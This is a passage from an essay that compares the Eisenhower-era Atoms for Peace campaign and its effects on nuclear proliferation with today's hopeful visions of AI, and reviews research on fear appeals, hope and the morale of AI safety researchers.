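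The panel believed few Americans understood any of this. "The present danger is not of hysteria but of complacency", it wrote, in a passage quoted by the historian Ira Chernus in *Candor And Korea*. It urged the government to be candid, and the new administration began a campaign known as Project Candor, or Operation Candor. C. D. Jackson, Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare, planned a series of radio and television talks called "The Age of Peril".

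A committee of the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence, wanted the campaign's candor to win support for government policy, including higher taxes. It also wanted Americans to believe that an atomic bomb differs only in degree from other weapons. In March 1953 Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboos on using the bomb would have to go. They wanted the public to be alarmed about the Soviet Union without fearing America's own bombs.

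In April 1953 Eisenhower gave a widely praised speech about peace, then quickly went back to talking about threats. Chernus attributes the change partly to the administration's fear that talk of peace and hope would make Americans unwilling to keep paying for the cold war. Officials who could shape what the public heard were therefore making the urgency claim.

Others in the government thought the frank version would do harm. George Humphrey, the Treasury secretary, objected to giving people such grim facts before the government could say what it would do about them. He worried about what psychologists now call efficacy, since a frightened public with nothing to do might panic or give up. Eisenhower answered that a free government needs a well-informed public, but he also turned down the gloomy drafts. According to *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor*, from the nuclear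 history newsletter You Might Want to Know, he did so because they described plenty of bombing and offered no hope.

### The speech

In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb about twenty times as powerful as its first. Soon afterwards Eisenhower thought of an international bank of nuclear fuel, to which both countries would contribute uranium for peaceful use. The bank also had a military purpose. The United States had far more bomb material than the Soviet Union, so equal contributions would hurt the Soviets more and might keep them from ever having enough for a knockout blow. The plan did not need inspectors on Soviet soil, which Moscow had refused in earlier talks. If the Soviets declined, they would look bad to poor countries that wanted electricity.

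Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, worked out how to protect the bank from theft by diluting the fuel in so much liquid that a thief would need a supertanker full of it to make one bomb. He also warned Eisenhower that hydrogen bombs need much less of this fuel for each large explosion, so the bank would not delay the danger for long if the Soviets learned to make them.

When Eisenhower presented the plan to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, he kept some of the candor about nuclear danger. He said that the American stockpile was already many times more powerful than all the explosives of the Second World War, and that even a vast lead in weapons could not prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack. Then he proposed an international agency to bring electricity to "the power-starved areas of the world". He wanted people everywhere to start losing their "fear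 of the atom".

The speech put the danger before the promise, but the campaign that followed gave the danger much less attention. The administration never broadcast "The Age of Peril".

### Reactors, fuel and films

In 1954 Congress loosened the secrecy law of 1946 so that American companies could sell nuclear technology to countries that promised not to use it for weapons. The government trained foreign scientists at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, declassified hundreds of studies and helped friendly countries build small research reactors. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the United States exported more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium, which can also fuel a bomb, to 30 countries. The Soviet Union started a similar programme and exported more than 11 tons.

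In 1955 the United Nations held a conference on peaceful atomic energy in Geneva. The Americans exhibited a working research reactor, and the French went further by explaining how to extract plutonium, one of the two main bomb materials, from used reactor fuel. NuclearPolicy101 argues that this disclosure helped turn a programme for sharing peaceful technology into one that assisted weapons projects. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Its statute requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and also to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes.

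At a New Delhi trade fair in late 1955, nearly two million Indians saw an American exhibit on atomic energy that included working models and a 30-foot-high reactor diagram. In the United States, General Electric sponsored *A Is for Atom* (1953), a cartoon that explained atomic physics and its uses through friendly characters. Walt Disney's *Our Friend the Atom* (1957) retold the story of a fisherman who frees a genie from a bottle. The genie threatens to kill him, but the fisherman tricks it back inside and wins his wishes. The genie's threat stood for the danger of atomic power, but it came at the start of the story and the fisherman overcame it within minutes.

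In September 1954, Strauss made his famous prediction to an audience of science writers that their children would probably have electricity "too cheap to meter". He also expected them to know famine only from history books, travel with little danger and live far longer than their parents, as doctors conquered disease and learned what causes ageing. "Machines of Loving Grace" makes very similar predictions.

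People still disagree about what he meant. Some of his defenders say he was thinking of fusion, the process that powers the sun, which the commission was then studying in secret. Critics answer that he did not say so, and his listeners could only have taken him to mean the ordinary reactors the commission was promoting. The critics' point matters more for how hopeful talk affects an audience, because listeners respond to what they hear. In *Atoms for Peace*, a collection of essays written fifty years after Eisenhower's speech, Pilat calls the hope of electricity too cheap to meter unrealistic.

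Secret policy papers from the same period were much less hopeful. The table draws on quotations that Peter Lavoy, a former Pentagon official, collected in the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*.

| What officials told the public | What officials wrote in secret |
|---|---|
| Fear of the atom will begin to disappear (December 1953) | The United States will treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions" (October 1953) |
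| Electricity will be too cheap to meter (September 1954) | Atomic power is unlikely to be competitive "for a decade or more" (March 1955) |
| America will share the peaceful atom to help mankind (from December 1953) | Exports will preserve American leadership, reduce Soviet influence and secure supplies of uranium (March 1955) |

### Whether hope made people less afraid

During Eisenhower's eight years in office, the American stockpile grew from 1,005 weapons to more than 20,000, about 45% a year. The simplest version of the urgency claim is that hopeful talk calmed the public while this happened. Nuclear Engineering International says that Atoms for Peace gave "political cover" to the largest build-up in American history. Kenneth Osgood's *Total Cold War* (2006) treats the campaign as propaganda that helped people live with a growing arsenal by drawing their attention to medicine and electricity.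 A critical essay in Time concludes that the "stunt largely worked", because images of a peace-loving America and a life-giving atom have lasted.

The nuclear build-up did not depend on the speech. Eisenhower approved the strategy behind the build-up in October 1953, about six weeks before he spoke at the United Nations. The strategy, set out in a secret paper (National Security Council, 1953), made a large nuclear force the basis of American defence, partly because it cost less than a large army. The Council's members supported the build-up because they feared a Soviet attack, not because they were complacent about nuclear war.

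In *Candor And Korea*, Chernus shows that they also wanted the public to be afraid of one, so that it would accept the cost. This makes it hard to say what a loss of urgency would have done. Americans might have paid for fewer weapons if Atoms for Peace had made them less worried about the Soviet Union, but accepted more if it had made them less worried about the weapons. Similarly, a reader who becomes less afraid of China's AI may support a slower race, while one who becomes less afraid of AI itself may support a faster one.

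The Atoms for Peace campaign did not leave people indifferent to nuclear testing, which suggests that it did not calm them about the weapons. In March 1954, less than three months after the speech, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. Over the next few years scientists explained how fallout from such tests travels around the world and enters milk and bones. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing, signed by thousands of scientists. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

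Touran (2019), summarising the Atomic Energy Commission's official history of the same years in *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War*, writes that the early effort to build a peaceful nuclear industry coincided with a growing public understanding of fallout. The protests therefore grew while the government was promoting peaceful nuclear power. In *Nuclear Fear* (1988), Spencer Weart describes the hopes and fears of those decades as existing side by side, with people later transferring some of their fear of bombs to reactors.

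This is good evidence against a strong version of the urgency claim, that a hopeful campaign can make a whole public complacent. It is weaker evidence against a modest version, that such a campaign can delay or weaken protest. If the government had broadcast "The Age of Peril", the protests might have started earlier, or demanded an end to the weapons as well as the tests. Nobody can test this, because there is no America that didn't hear Eisenhower's speech to use as a comparison.

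Public concern collapsed only after the treaty. The historian Paul Boyer found that nuclear war ranked high among Americans' worries at the end of the 1950s and had nearly vanished from them by the mid-1960s, although both sides kept testing underground and adding missiles. His explanations include the impression that the risk had fallen, the disappearance of visible explosions, the Vietnam War, and the promise of the peaceful atom. If he is right, a hopeful vision contributed to complacency, but the treaty, a real but partial success, probably contributed more. Similarly, the message that calmed readers in Hornsey and Fielding's climate experiment was about progress rather than a perfect world.

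The ash that fell on a fishing boat in the Pacific also alarmed people more than any warning had. It made an invisible danger feel real, which Candor's planners had been trying to do with words. The focus groups that took AI catastrophe seriously only after hearing about the attack on Hugging Face responded in much the same way.

### Whether the vision hid an unsolved danger

The unsolved problem of Atoms for Peace was that a country can use much of the same equipment to make electricity and bombs. Officials had known this since at least 1946, when a State Department report called peaceful and military development "interchangeable and interdependent" for much of their course and concluded that individual countries could not be trusted to develop atomic power on their own.

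In private talks in 1954, Soviet diplomats asked how the United States could slow the spread of weapons by giving away reactors that produce plutonium. The objection was sound, according to NuclearPolicy101. Eisenhower and Strauss had made sure that nobody could easily turn fuel from the bank into bombs, but they had not considered the larger problem of the plutonium that forms inside a reactor as it runs. A State Department study then proposed that the IAEA run its own plants for making and reprocessing fuel, so that developing countries would not need their own, but the agency did not yet exist and only four countries had the necessary skills.

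During the negotiations over the IAEA, the American ambassador James Wadsworth tried to require countries that received power reactors to hand over their used fuel for safekeeping. India, the Soviet Union and several developing countries objected, the talks stalled, and the administration told Wadsworth to give way. NuclearPolicy101 gives three reasons. Eisenhower did not want to lose the agency or the momentum behind his proposal. Officials were thinking mainly about a decisive Soviet attack and much less about small countries with a few bombs. And Eisenhower doubted that nuclear power would be economical within a decade, if ever, so there seemed to be plenty of time to deal with the plutonium in the used fuel.

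The last reason complicates the usual claim that hopeful visions breed complacency. Eisenhower postponed the problem partly because he did not believe his own administration's promises. If he had expected cheap nuclear power within a few years, he would also have had to expect the plutonium that came with it. Similarly, a legislator who thinks talk of superintelligence is salesmanship may see no hurry about AI safeguards, while one who believes in the benefits may also believe in the danger.

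Some officials did warn of the risk. In September 1955 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main advisory committee, told the State Department that without effective international controls "even a country like India" would start making weapons once it had some plutonium. According to Lavoy, most officials understood the risk in general terms but engaged in wishful thinking, overestimating their control over what other countries did and paying too little attention to why those countries might want a bomb.

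### India, Israel, Pakistan and Iran

India proved Rabi right. In February 1955 the United States sold it ten tons of heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons, for a research reactor that Canada was supplying. The reactor was still four years from completion. Between 1954 and 1974 Washington gave India more than $93 million in loans and grants, mostly for a power station at Tarapur. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, called American safeguards "onerous" and something of an insult. The Americans refused his request for technical information about the effects of nuclear explosions, but Lavoy says they never suspected that he wanted weapons. In 1974 India exploded a device that used plutonium from the Canadian reactor.

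The other cases are less direct. Israel received a small American research reactor, but the plutonium for its weapons came from a larger one built with French help. Pakistan also received American training and a research reactor, but it made its first bombs from uranium enriched using designs taken from a European company. Glick-Unterman's *Atomizing Iran* connects Eisenhower's policy with the beginning of Iran's nuclear programme, though Iran obtained its enrichment technology much later and from other sources. In all three countries, the programme mainly supplied a first generation of trained people and a government agency with an interest in nuclear technology.

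Old equipment can also remain dangerous long after enthusiasm for it has faded. Peace Magazine's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace* describes how thieves, still unidentified, stole from a reactor in Kinshasa that the programme had supplied.

Weiss (2003) argued in *Atoms for Peace* that the programme had sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, and considered the question long settled. Lavoy replied that this was correct but incomplete. India, Israel and Pakistan had diverted American help to military uses, he agreed, and India and Pakistan would have found it much harder to build a bomb without it. But the programme also produced the IAEA, the practice of inspecting reactors, and the expectation that most countries will not build bombs. Lavoy thought these helped to detect and stop military work in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea.

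Taiwan and South Korea also appear on NuclearPolicy101's list of countries whose weapons efforts benefited from the exchange of nuclear technology. The two accounts are compatible, because the same programme can help a country start work on a bomb and provide the inspectors who detect it.

The disagreement is about what would have happened without Atoms for Peace. The IAEA Bulletin (2003) concedes that the programme sped up the spread of nuclear knowledge, but argues that secrecy could not have stopped that spread and would probably not have produced a framework of rules. This is plausible, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb about four years after Hiroshima despite American secrecy. However, the programme created the IAEA, so the agency has an obvious interest in defending it.

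Lavoy also points to forecasts that did not come true. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The warning itself may have helped limit the spread, since Kennedy's fear was a reason to negotiate the treaties that followed. Hans Jonas had such cases in mind when he objected to mocking prophets whose prophecies help prevent the disaster.

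### What the statistics show

Political scientists have compared many countries to test whether civilian nuclear help usually leads to weapons, since individual cases can't settle the question. Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 agreements between governments to exchange nuclear materials and technology for peaceful purposes. In a 2009 article, quoted in The Trumpet's *"Atoms for Peace" Has Become Atoms for War*, he found that a country with at least one agreement was 500% more likely to begin a weapons programme than one with none. He argues that civilian help gives a government trained staff, equipment and material, which make a weapons programme cheaper and seem more likely to succeed.

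An increase of 500% means six times the risk, which may still be small. Suppose, for illustration, that a country without an agreement has a 0.1% chance each year of starting a weapons programme, or about 3% over 30 years. With an agreement, the chance is 0.6% each year and about 17% over 30 years. Most countries with agreements would never start a programme, but the world would have many more weapons programmes than it would without the agreements.

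In a 2017 article in the same journal, *International Security*, Nicholas Miller found instead that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely than those without them to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He accepts that such programmes give a country more technical ability, but argues that they also make a secret weapons project easier to detect. They also give the country more to lose from sanctions, because it needs foreign fuel and parts to keep its reactors running.

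Fuhrmann studied agreements, which may involve only some training and a small research reactor, whereas Miller studied energy programmes, which involve large power stations that depend on foreign suppliers. Atoms for Peace mostly provided training and small research reactors in its early years, so Fuhrmann's result applies to it more directly. That result is weakened because governments that already want a bomb have a special reason to sign agreements, as Bhabha's requests suggest, and statistical controls can only partly remove this effect.

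Civilian nuclear aid may even hinder a weapons program. Hymans (2023), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that training abroad gives scientists more power to resist their own government and makes it easier for them to leave for better jobs in rich countries. His example is Yugoslavia under Tito, which received very generous aid and never built a weapon. One country cannot show how often this happens, but it illustrates that scientists who receive technical aid can have goals that differ from their government's.

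The evidence indicates that Atoms for Peace made weapons easier to build for a few determined governments, and that officials went ahead without solving a problem they knew about. It is uncertain whether the program ultimately left the world with more nuclear-armed countries, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the inspections that came with it.

### Arms control and inspections

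The campaign could have done little harm by displacing negotiations to limit weapons, because there were few to displace. Chernus reports that by mid-1953, several months before Eisenhower thought of the fuel bank, the administration had decided against any serious disarmament initiative. In *Apocalypse Management* he argues that Eisenhower never sought genuine reconciliation with the Soviet Union, and that the "peace" he spoke of was only an endless effort to manage the threat. On this reading the speech diverted nobody from disarmament, though it may have hidden that nobody in the administration was working on it.

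Other historians judge Eisenhower more kindly, with some evidence. In 1956 he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop producing bomb material, with the IAEA eventually checking that they had. Dulles told Congress that the main attraction of this plan, and of Atoms for Peace, was to keep the Soviets from ever having a stockpile large enough for "a completely devastating attack". Neither plan achieved that. Robert Strong, in a study of Eisenhower and arms control, finds that negotiations with the Soviet Union made very little progress in these years. He also finds that his two main examples, Atoms for Peace and a plan for each country to fly over the other's territory, had their greatest effect on the day Eisenhower announced them.

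The fuel bank never became the great store of uranium that Eisenhower had described, and the IAEA instead became an international inspector that oversees nuclear deals between countries. Lavoy regards the 1968 Nonproliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology, as a refined version of Eisenhower's bargain. Eisenhower's hopeful speech was partly propaganda, but it helped create the main system for checking that countries keep these promises.

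The inspections were weak from the start. Congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 established that inspectors would probably discover a diversion of nuclear material only after it had happened, and that as much as 10% of the material in fuel production could go missing even under strict rules. According to NuclearPolicy101, the system still has versions of these faults. Some of the weakness came from pursuing the vision, since Washington dropped its demand for used fuel partly to save the agency. This is the best evidence here for the claim that positive visions divert effort from managing risk, though the campaign displaced a stricter version of itself.

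### How far the comparison with AI goes

Several people who write about AI have drawn on nuclear history. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies share AI's benefits with countries that support it, and compares this offer to Atoms for Peace. Cullen O'Keefe adapted the name for "Chips for Peace", his 2024 proposal that the United States and its allies regulate the most capable AI, share its benefits and prevent other countries from undercutting the rules. In 2023 Altman and two colleagues suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority. They note that many such proposals began by stating that nuclear energy has a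 dual nature.

That dual nature is the strongest reason to take the comparison seriously. Nuclear technology offers electricity and AI offers cures, but both also threaten catastrophe, so anyone who shares the benefits may share the means of destruction. Amodei's coalition would face the same choice as Wadsworth, because countries with something to offer will ask for the technology without the conditions. Bhabha got his heavy water when Washington was eager to please India, and a government courting allies in an AI race would have a similar motive to be lenient.

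But a reactor has no goals, and nobody in 1953 feared that one would deceive its operators. Atoms for Peace is therefore a precedent for the dangers Nielsen describes, in which people misuse technology that works, but it offers little evidence about loss of control. Nuclear optimism had no counterpart to the assumption that AI will be aligned. The closest was the assumption that safeguards would work, which engineers and diplomats could test one country at a time.

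The public of the 1950s also had a reason to fear nuclear weapons that has no equivalent for AI today. The Eisenhower Library estimates that the two bombs dropped on Japan killed about 106,000 people, and anybody could see photographs of the ruins. Those memories may be why hopeful films did so little to prevent the protests. There are no photographs of an AI catastrophe, so a hopeful vision might calm people more easily now, though there might equally be less fear to calm.

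In 1953 the government also controlled the facts more tightly than Amodei could. It alone knew the size of its stockpile, so when it shelved "The Age of Peril", nobody else could give the same talks with the same authority. Critics answered Amodei's hopeful essay within weeks, and he later published the frightening one himself. But companies do hold private test results that outsiders can't check, and a company that published its visions while keeping those results secret would be closer to the government of 1953.

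Inspection may be easier for AI in one respect, because inspectors can count chips and data centres, as Plan A proposes, much as they weigh uranium. It may be harder in another, because a finished model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original. Time is the larger difficulty. Nineteen years passed between the sale of heavy water to India and the Indian test, and fifteen between Eisenhower's speech and the Nonproliferation Treaty, so governments had time to correct some of their early mistakes. If superintelligence comes as quickly as Plan A warns it could, safeguards that officials had put off would probably arrive too late.

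## Whether hope keeps researchers and the public engaged

Negotiators and protesters had to persist for the fifteen years between Eisenhower's speech and the Nonproliferation Treaty. People who worry about AI may have less time, but they still need colleagues who keep working on the problem and a public that keeps asking for safeguards. Defenders of positive visions say that fear alone cannot keep either group engaged.

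One reply to the worry about complacency is that hope keeps people engaged. It rests on the claims that members of the public who hear only warnings, and learn of nothing they can do, will deny the danger or resign themselves to it, and that researchers who can't picture success will burn out or leave. Psychologists have tested the claim about the public since the 1950s, mostly on subjects such as smoking and vaccination. Support for the claim about researchers comes mainly from what individuals say about themselves.

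### How a warning can fail

According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, the psychologists Janis and Feshbach found in 1953 that people may defend themselves against an alarming message by no longer paying attention, aggressively rejecting the speaker's arguments, or forgetting the message and playing down the threat.

Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, tried to explain why fear appeals fail when they do, using a theory called the extended parallel process model. *Assessment of Local Public Health Workers' Willingness to Respond to Pandemic Influenza*, which applies the model to health workers, describes it as two judgements made in order. A listener first considers how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or improbable, she ignores the message. If it seems serious, she considers efficacy, meaning whether she could do what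 the message recommends and whether doing it would work. If she thinks so, she acts to reduce the danger. If she doesn't, she tries to reduce her fear instead.

People reduce their fear by denying or avoiding a warning. They may also argue back or suspect manipulation, as *Perceived threat and fear responses to e-cigarette warning label messages* describes. In Witte's account, fear itself leads people to reject a warning, while their judgement of the threat and of their own power to act persuades them.

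Suppose an article tells a nurse that superintelligence may kill everyone within ten years and asks her to write to her representative in Congress. If she thinks the threat is science fiction, she puts the article down without being afraid. Witte's model predicts that if she believes the threat but thinks her letter would change nothing, she will stop thinking about the subject or decide the writer wants attention. Describing a future in which diseases are cured would not help in either case unless the article also showed her how people like her could bring that future about.

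### What frightening messages did in experiments

A strict version of this theory implies that a frightening message with no remedy does harm. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues tested that prediction in *Appealing to Fear* (2015) by combining 127 articles, covering 27,372 people in 248 separate groups. Each experiment compared people who received a more frightening message with those who received a milder one or none, then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

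| Messages | Groups | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All frightening messages | 248 | 0.29 |
| With a statement that people can act or that acting works | 92 | 0.43 |
| Without such a statement | 154 | 0.21 |
| Recommending something people do once | 82 | 0.43 |
| Recommending something people must keep doing | 166 | 0.21 |
| About the environment or society | 13 | 0.24 |
| Very frightening, compared with moderately frightening | 21 | −0.05 |

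Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29, about as large as the gain from mental contrasting. Adding a statement about efficacy doubled the effect, as Witte would expect. But messages without one still worked, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which any backfired. Frightening messages therefore work better than the reply about hope suggests. The hopeful climate messages that Geiger and colleagues pooled had an average effect of only 0.08, but the two figures can't be compared directly because the comparison groups were different.

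Averages can hide people whom a warning drives away. In one study of bulimia in the collection, the frightening message had an effect of −0.60 without a statement about efficacy and 1.40 with one, though each figure comes from only 22 people. An earlier review by Witte and Allen, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, also found that people reacted most defensively when a strong warning came with a weak message about efficacy.

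Specialists still disagree. An encyclopedia entry, *Appeals* (2022), concludes that frightening messages work only when perceived efficacy is high. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message mentioned it, while the entry refers to whether the listener perceives it. Drivers already know how to fasten a seat belt, so a warning about crashes can work without explaining it. Most people who hear that superintelligence may kill them know of no similar precaution, so a warning about AI that suggests no action would probably have a smaller effect than the 0.21 in the table.

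There are other reasons to expect a smaller effect for AI. Messages that stressed how bad an outcome would be, but not that the listener was personally at risk, strengthened people's intentions to act without clearly changing their behaviour. Warnings of extinction can easily have the same limitation, since many people accept that extinction would be terrible but doubt that it will happen. The threat of death may also work differently from other threats. In *An empirical comparison of the Extended Parallel Process Model*, Witte's model predicted how people responded to the threat of arrest or injury, but their responses to the threat of death were better predicted by how much their sense of self depended on the behaviour.

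It is also unclear whether an already worried public needs a more frightening message. In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, readers of a more threatening article about the pandemic felt slightly more threatened than readers of a milder one, but they did not intend to take more precautions. This is a weak test because the difference in how threatening people found the articles was so small. Still, the result fits the last row of the table, where fear beyond a moderate amount had no added effect.

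Almost all this research also fails to measure what people actually do. The Communication Initiative summarises a review of frightening messages about vaccines in which only one study measured behaviour. That study found that adding a frightening element to a flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

### The research that advocates cite

People who want more hopeful writing about AI draw on research into loss aversion, climate news and health campaigns. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, seems to favour warnings. One advocate of hopeful writing concedes this but doubts that the finding applies to human extinction, because Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 paper dealt with hypothetical gambles whose odds people knew. Nobody knows the odds of extinction, which would affect everyone.

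It is reasonable to doubt that loss aversion favors frightening messages, and the findings of Tannenbaum and colleagues add to that doubt. Other researchers had used the theory to predict that such messages would work better for tests that may bring bad news, such as cancer screening, than for preventive habits. The effects were 0.35 for the tests and 0.27 for the habits, too close to show a real difference. But setting loss aversion aside only removes an argument for fear, so an advocate of hopeful messages still needs evidence that they work.

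She cites the psychologist and economist Per Espen Stoknes, who argues that stories of climate disaster produce guilt, denial and disengagement. She also cites an Oxford study in which more than 80% of climate news stories used a disaster framing, but that figure doesn't show how readers reacted.

Her best evidence is a 2012 meta-analysis of health messages. It found that describing the benefits of a healthy habit, such as quitting smoking or exercising, promoted it more effectively than describing what people lose by neglecting it. This is consistent with the results on fear, because a message about losses can work better than no message but less well than a message about benefits. But a smoker gets the benefits by quitting, while most visions of AI promise the reader cures whatever she does. A closer equivalent would promise a benefit that depends on the recommended action, such as patients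 trusting AI-designed drugs sooner if Congress requires independent testing.

The advocate also expects hopeful visions to attract better recruits, because she thinks the chance to avoid a catastrophe and build something extraordinary is a stronger offer than avoiding a catastrophe alone. She cites no study of recruits, and AI companies can also offer the chance to build something extraordinary.

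### Resignation about AI

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Bryson Gillette survey published by the Future of Life Institute, suggests that warnings haven't made people give up, since those who expect advanced AI to arrive whatever anyone wants still ask for rules. Of the 2,000 American adults questioned between 29 September and 5 October 2025, 75% thought that companies would develop AI as capable as human experts, and 67% thought that they would develop superhuman AI. Half expected expert-level AI to arrive with minimal safeguards. Yet nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe.

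The firm also tested how much people knew about what AI can already do. The table divides them by their scores.

| Opinion about superhuman AI | High score | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody will develop it | 77% | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody should develop it, at least until it is safe | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Possible extinction is a good reason not to develop it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Abundance is a good reason to develop it | 71% | 67% | 54% |

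In the survey, the best-informed people were the most likely to expect superhuman AI and the most opposed to building it under present conditions. They were also more impressed by the promise of abundance, so believing in the benefits did not go with less concern about the danger. The survey can't show that knowledge caused these views, since the best-informed were also more often college-educated and better off. Before asking about superhuman AI, the survey firm told people that several companies intended to build it and that many researchers expected it to follow expert-level AI quickly, which may have made its arrival seem more certain.

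People can also expect a technology to arrive without being fatalistic, just as someone who is sure a storm is coming can still board up her windows. Witte's model depends on people believing that their own efforts matter, but the published results contain no question about that belief. One worrying result is that one in five people trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, rising to 30% among those most concerned about AI's long-term effects. People who trust no one to act on their behalf have little reason to write to anyone asking for action.

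Such people may not lack hopeful messages. After Barak published his reassurance to young readers, one of them replied that experts contradict one another, so people have to make up their own minds. The reader said that most people aren't equipped to do that and give in to dread. The same reader resented comfort from a man who profits from the technology. A positive vision from an AI company could fail in the same way. The survey gives little support to the idea that the public hasn't heard about AI's potential benefits, because 83% said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

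### Working without expecting to win

Eliezer Yudkowsky severely tested the claim that hope keeps researchers engaged when he published an essay on April Fools' Day 2022 announcing that MIRI had adopted a strategy of "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that people working on it should help humanity die with more dignity by improving its chances of survival, even if those chances stayed close to zero. He gave a teasing answer to the question of whether he meant it.

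Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, with each doubling of the odds adding one unit. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1. Raising the chance of survival from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, and raising it from 0.1% to 0.2% almost exactly doubles them too. If a good future is worth 100, as in the earlier arithmetic, the first improvement is worth about 17 and the second only 0.1, but on Yudkowsky's measure each adds about one unit of dignity.

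His scale lets a pessimist see progress that would otherwise look like nothing, which changes how the work feels and perhaps whether she would rather do something else with her life. It rarely changes which project she should choose, because from any given starting point the project that adds most to the odds also adds most to the probability.

Yudkowsky also rejected a common way of staying cheerful, in which a researcher who finds the true odds unbearable assumes some unlikely good fortune and plans around it. He thought people rarely stop at one such assumption. Three assumptions, each with a 20% chance, are all true less than 1% of the time, so the researcher would almost always be planning for a world that doesn't exist. Pettit's "as if" account of hope comes close to this, while Martin's, which keeps to the actual odds, does not.

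Critics replied that the essay would demoralize the people it was meant to steady. Jeffrey Ladish, in "Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs" (2022), objected that talk of dying with dignity suggests giving up. He preferred a rule from card games, in which a losing player works out which cards could still save her and plays to win if she draws them. This keeps attention on winning, but a player who forgets how few such cards remain may fall into the wishful planning that Yudkowsky feared.

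This dispute resembles the one over positive visions. Yudkowsky told his readers to keep fighting, but someone who remembers only the title of his post could take it as permission to stop, just as a reader of "You will be OK" could forget Barak's note about catastrophe. Ladish based his argument on how he expected people to react and had no data.

Pessimism does not seem to have emptied the field of AI safety. By the estimate cited earlier, the number of people working on it full-time nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. This growth doesn't prove that morale was good, since new money and the success of ChatGPT brought people in, and a growing field can hide a steady loss of exhausted people. To detect that loss, researchers would have to survey the same people every year, including those who quit. The method already used to study public health workers would suit this well. Researchers could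 ask AI safety staff how serious they think the danger is, whether they think their own work can reduce it, and whether they expect to be doing it in two years.

### Courage, duty and small gains

Some people who have worked for years on a frightening problem say hope is not what keeps them going. In *Addressing climate change*, Scharf describes writing speeches for UN secretary-general Ban Ki-moon when countries adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015. The hall was full of hope that night. Ten years later, emissions were still rising, and she was working on rules for solar geoengineering, untested methods for cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. She says she entered that field out of "fear, not hope", because she was afraid somebody would use the technology without proper research or safeguards.

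Audiences always ask Scharf whether she has hope, but she thinks they should ask whether they have courage. She doesn't think about hope in her work because there is too much to do. She thinks doing the right thing may be enough, whatever the outcome. She also argues that if people acted only when success was likely, nobody would have negotiated the Paris Agreement.

Scharf's argument works well against the idea that people need optimism, but less well against the idea that they need the more modest hope described in philosophy's standard account. She campaigns for international rules, which would make little sense if she thought such rules could never help. Duty seems to replace confidence in success, but she still has some belief that the work could matter. She is also only one person who stayed, and colleagues who lost heart after Paris are less likely to have written essays like hers.

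In *Don't Let Climate Fatalism Become a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Ritchie bases her hope on small gains. A book about a world six degrees warmer terrified her at 14, but she now argues that action never becomes useless, because 1.7°C of warming is better than 1.9°C, and 1.9°C is better than 2.1°C. She still wants campaigners to admit that the 1.5°C target is out of reach, since people who have heard otherwise will stop trusting them when the world passes it.

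AI safety has no obvious equivalent to a tenth of a degree of avoided warming, because extinction, if that is the feared outcome, either happens or doesn't. Researchers can improve the odds of survival, which is what Yudkowsky's units count, but nobody can measure those odds directly, so a researcher may work for twenty years without learning whether she helped. Other goals give more feedback, since a team can see whether it caught a model lying or persuaded a government to require a test. Breaking the work into goals like these may do more for morale than describing life after superintelligence. In the experiments, fear was less effective at getting people to repeat an action than to do it once, and a research career requires repeated effort.

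### The employees' letter

AI companies are a useful place to study the effects of hope because their staff hear more about AI's promise than almost anyone. On 28 July 2026, employees of these companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence.

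The letter opens with a positive vision: "AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that outcome is not guaranteed." It then describes the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In Witte's terms, they believed in the threat and were asking for efficacy, since no single company could slow down without losing ground to its rivals.

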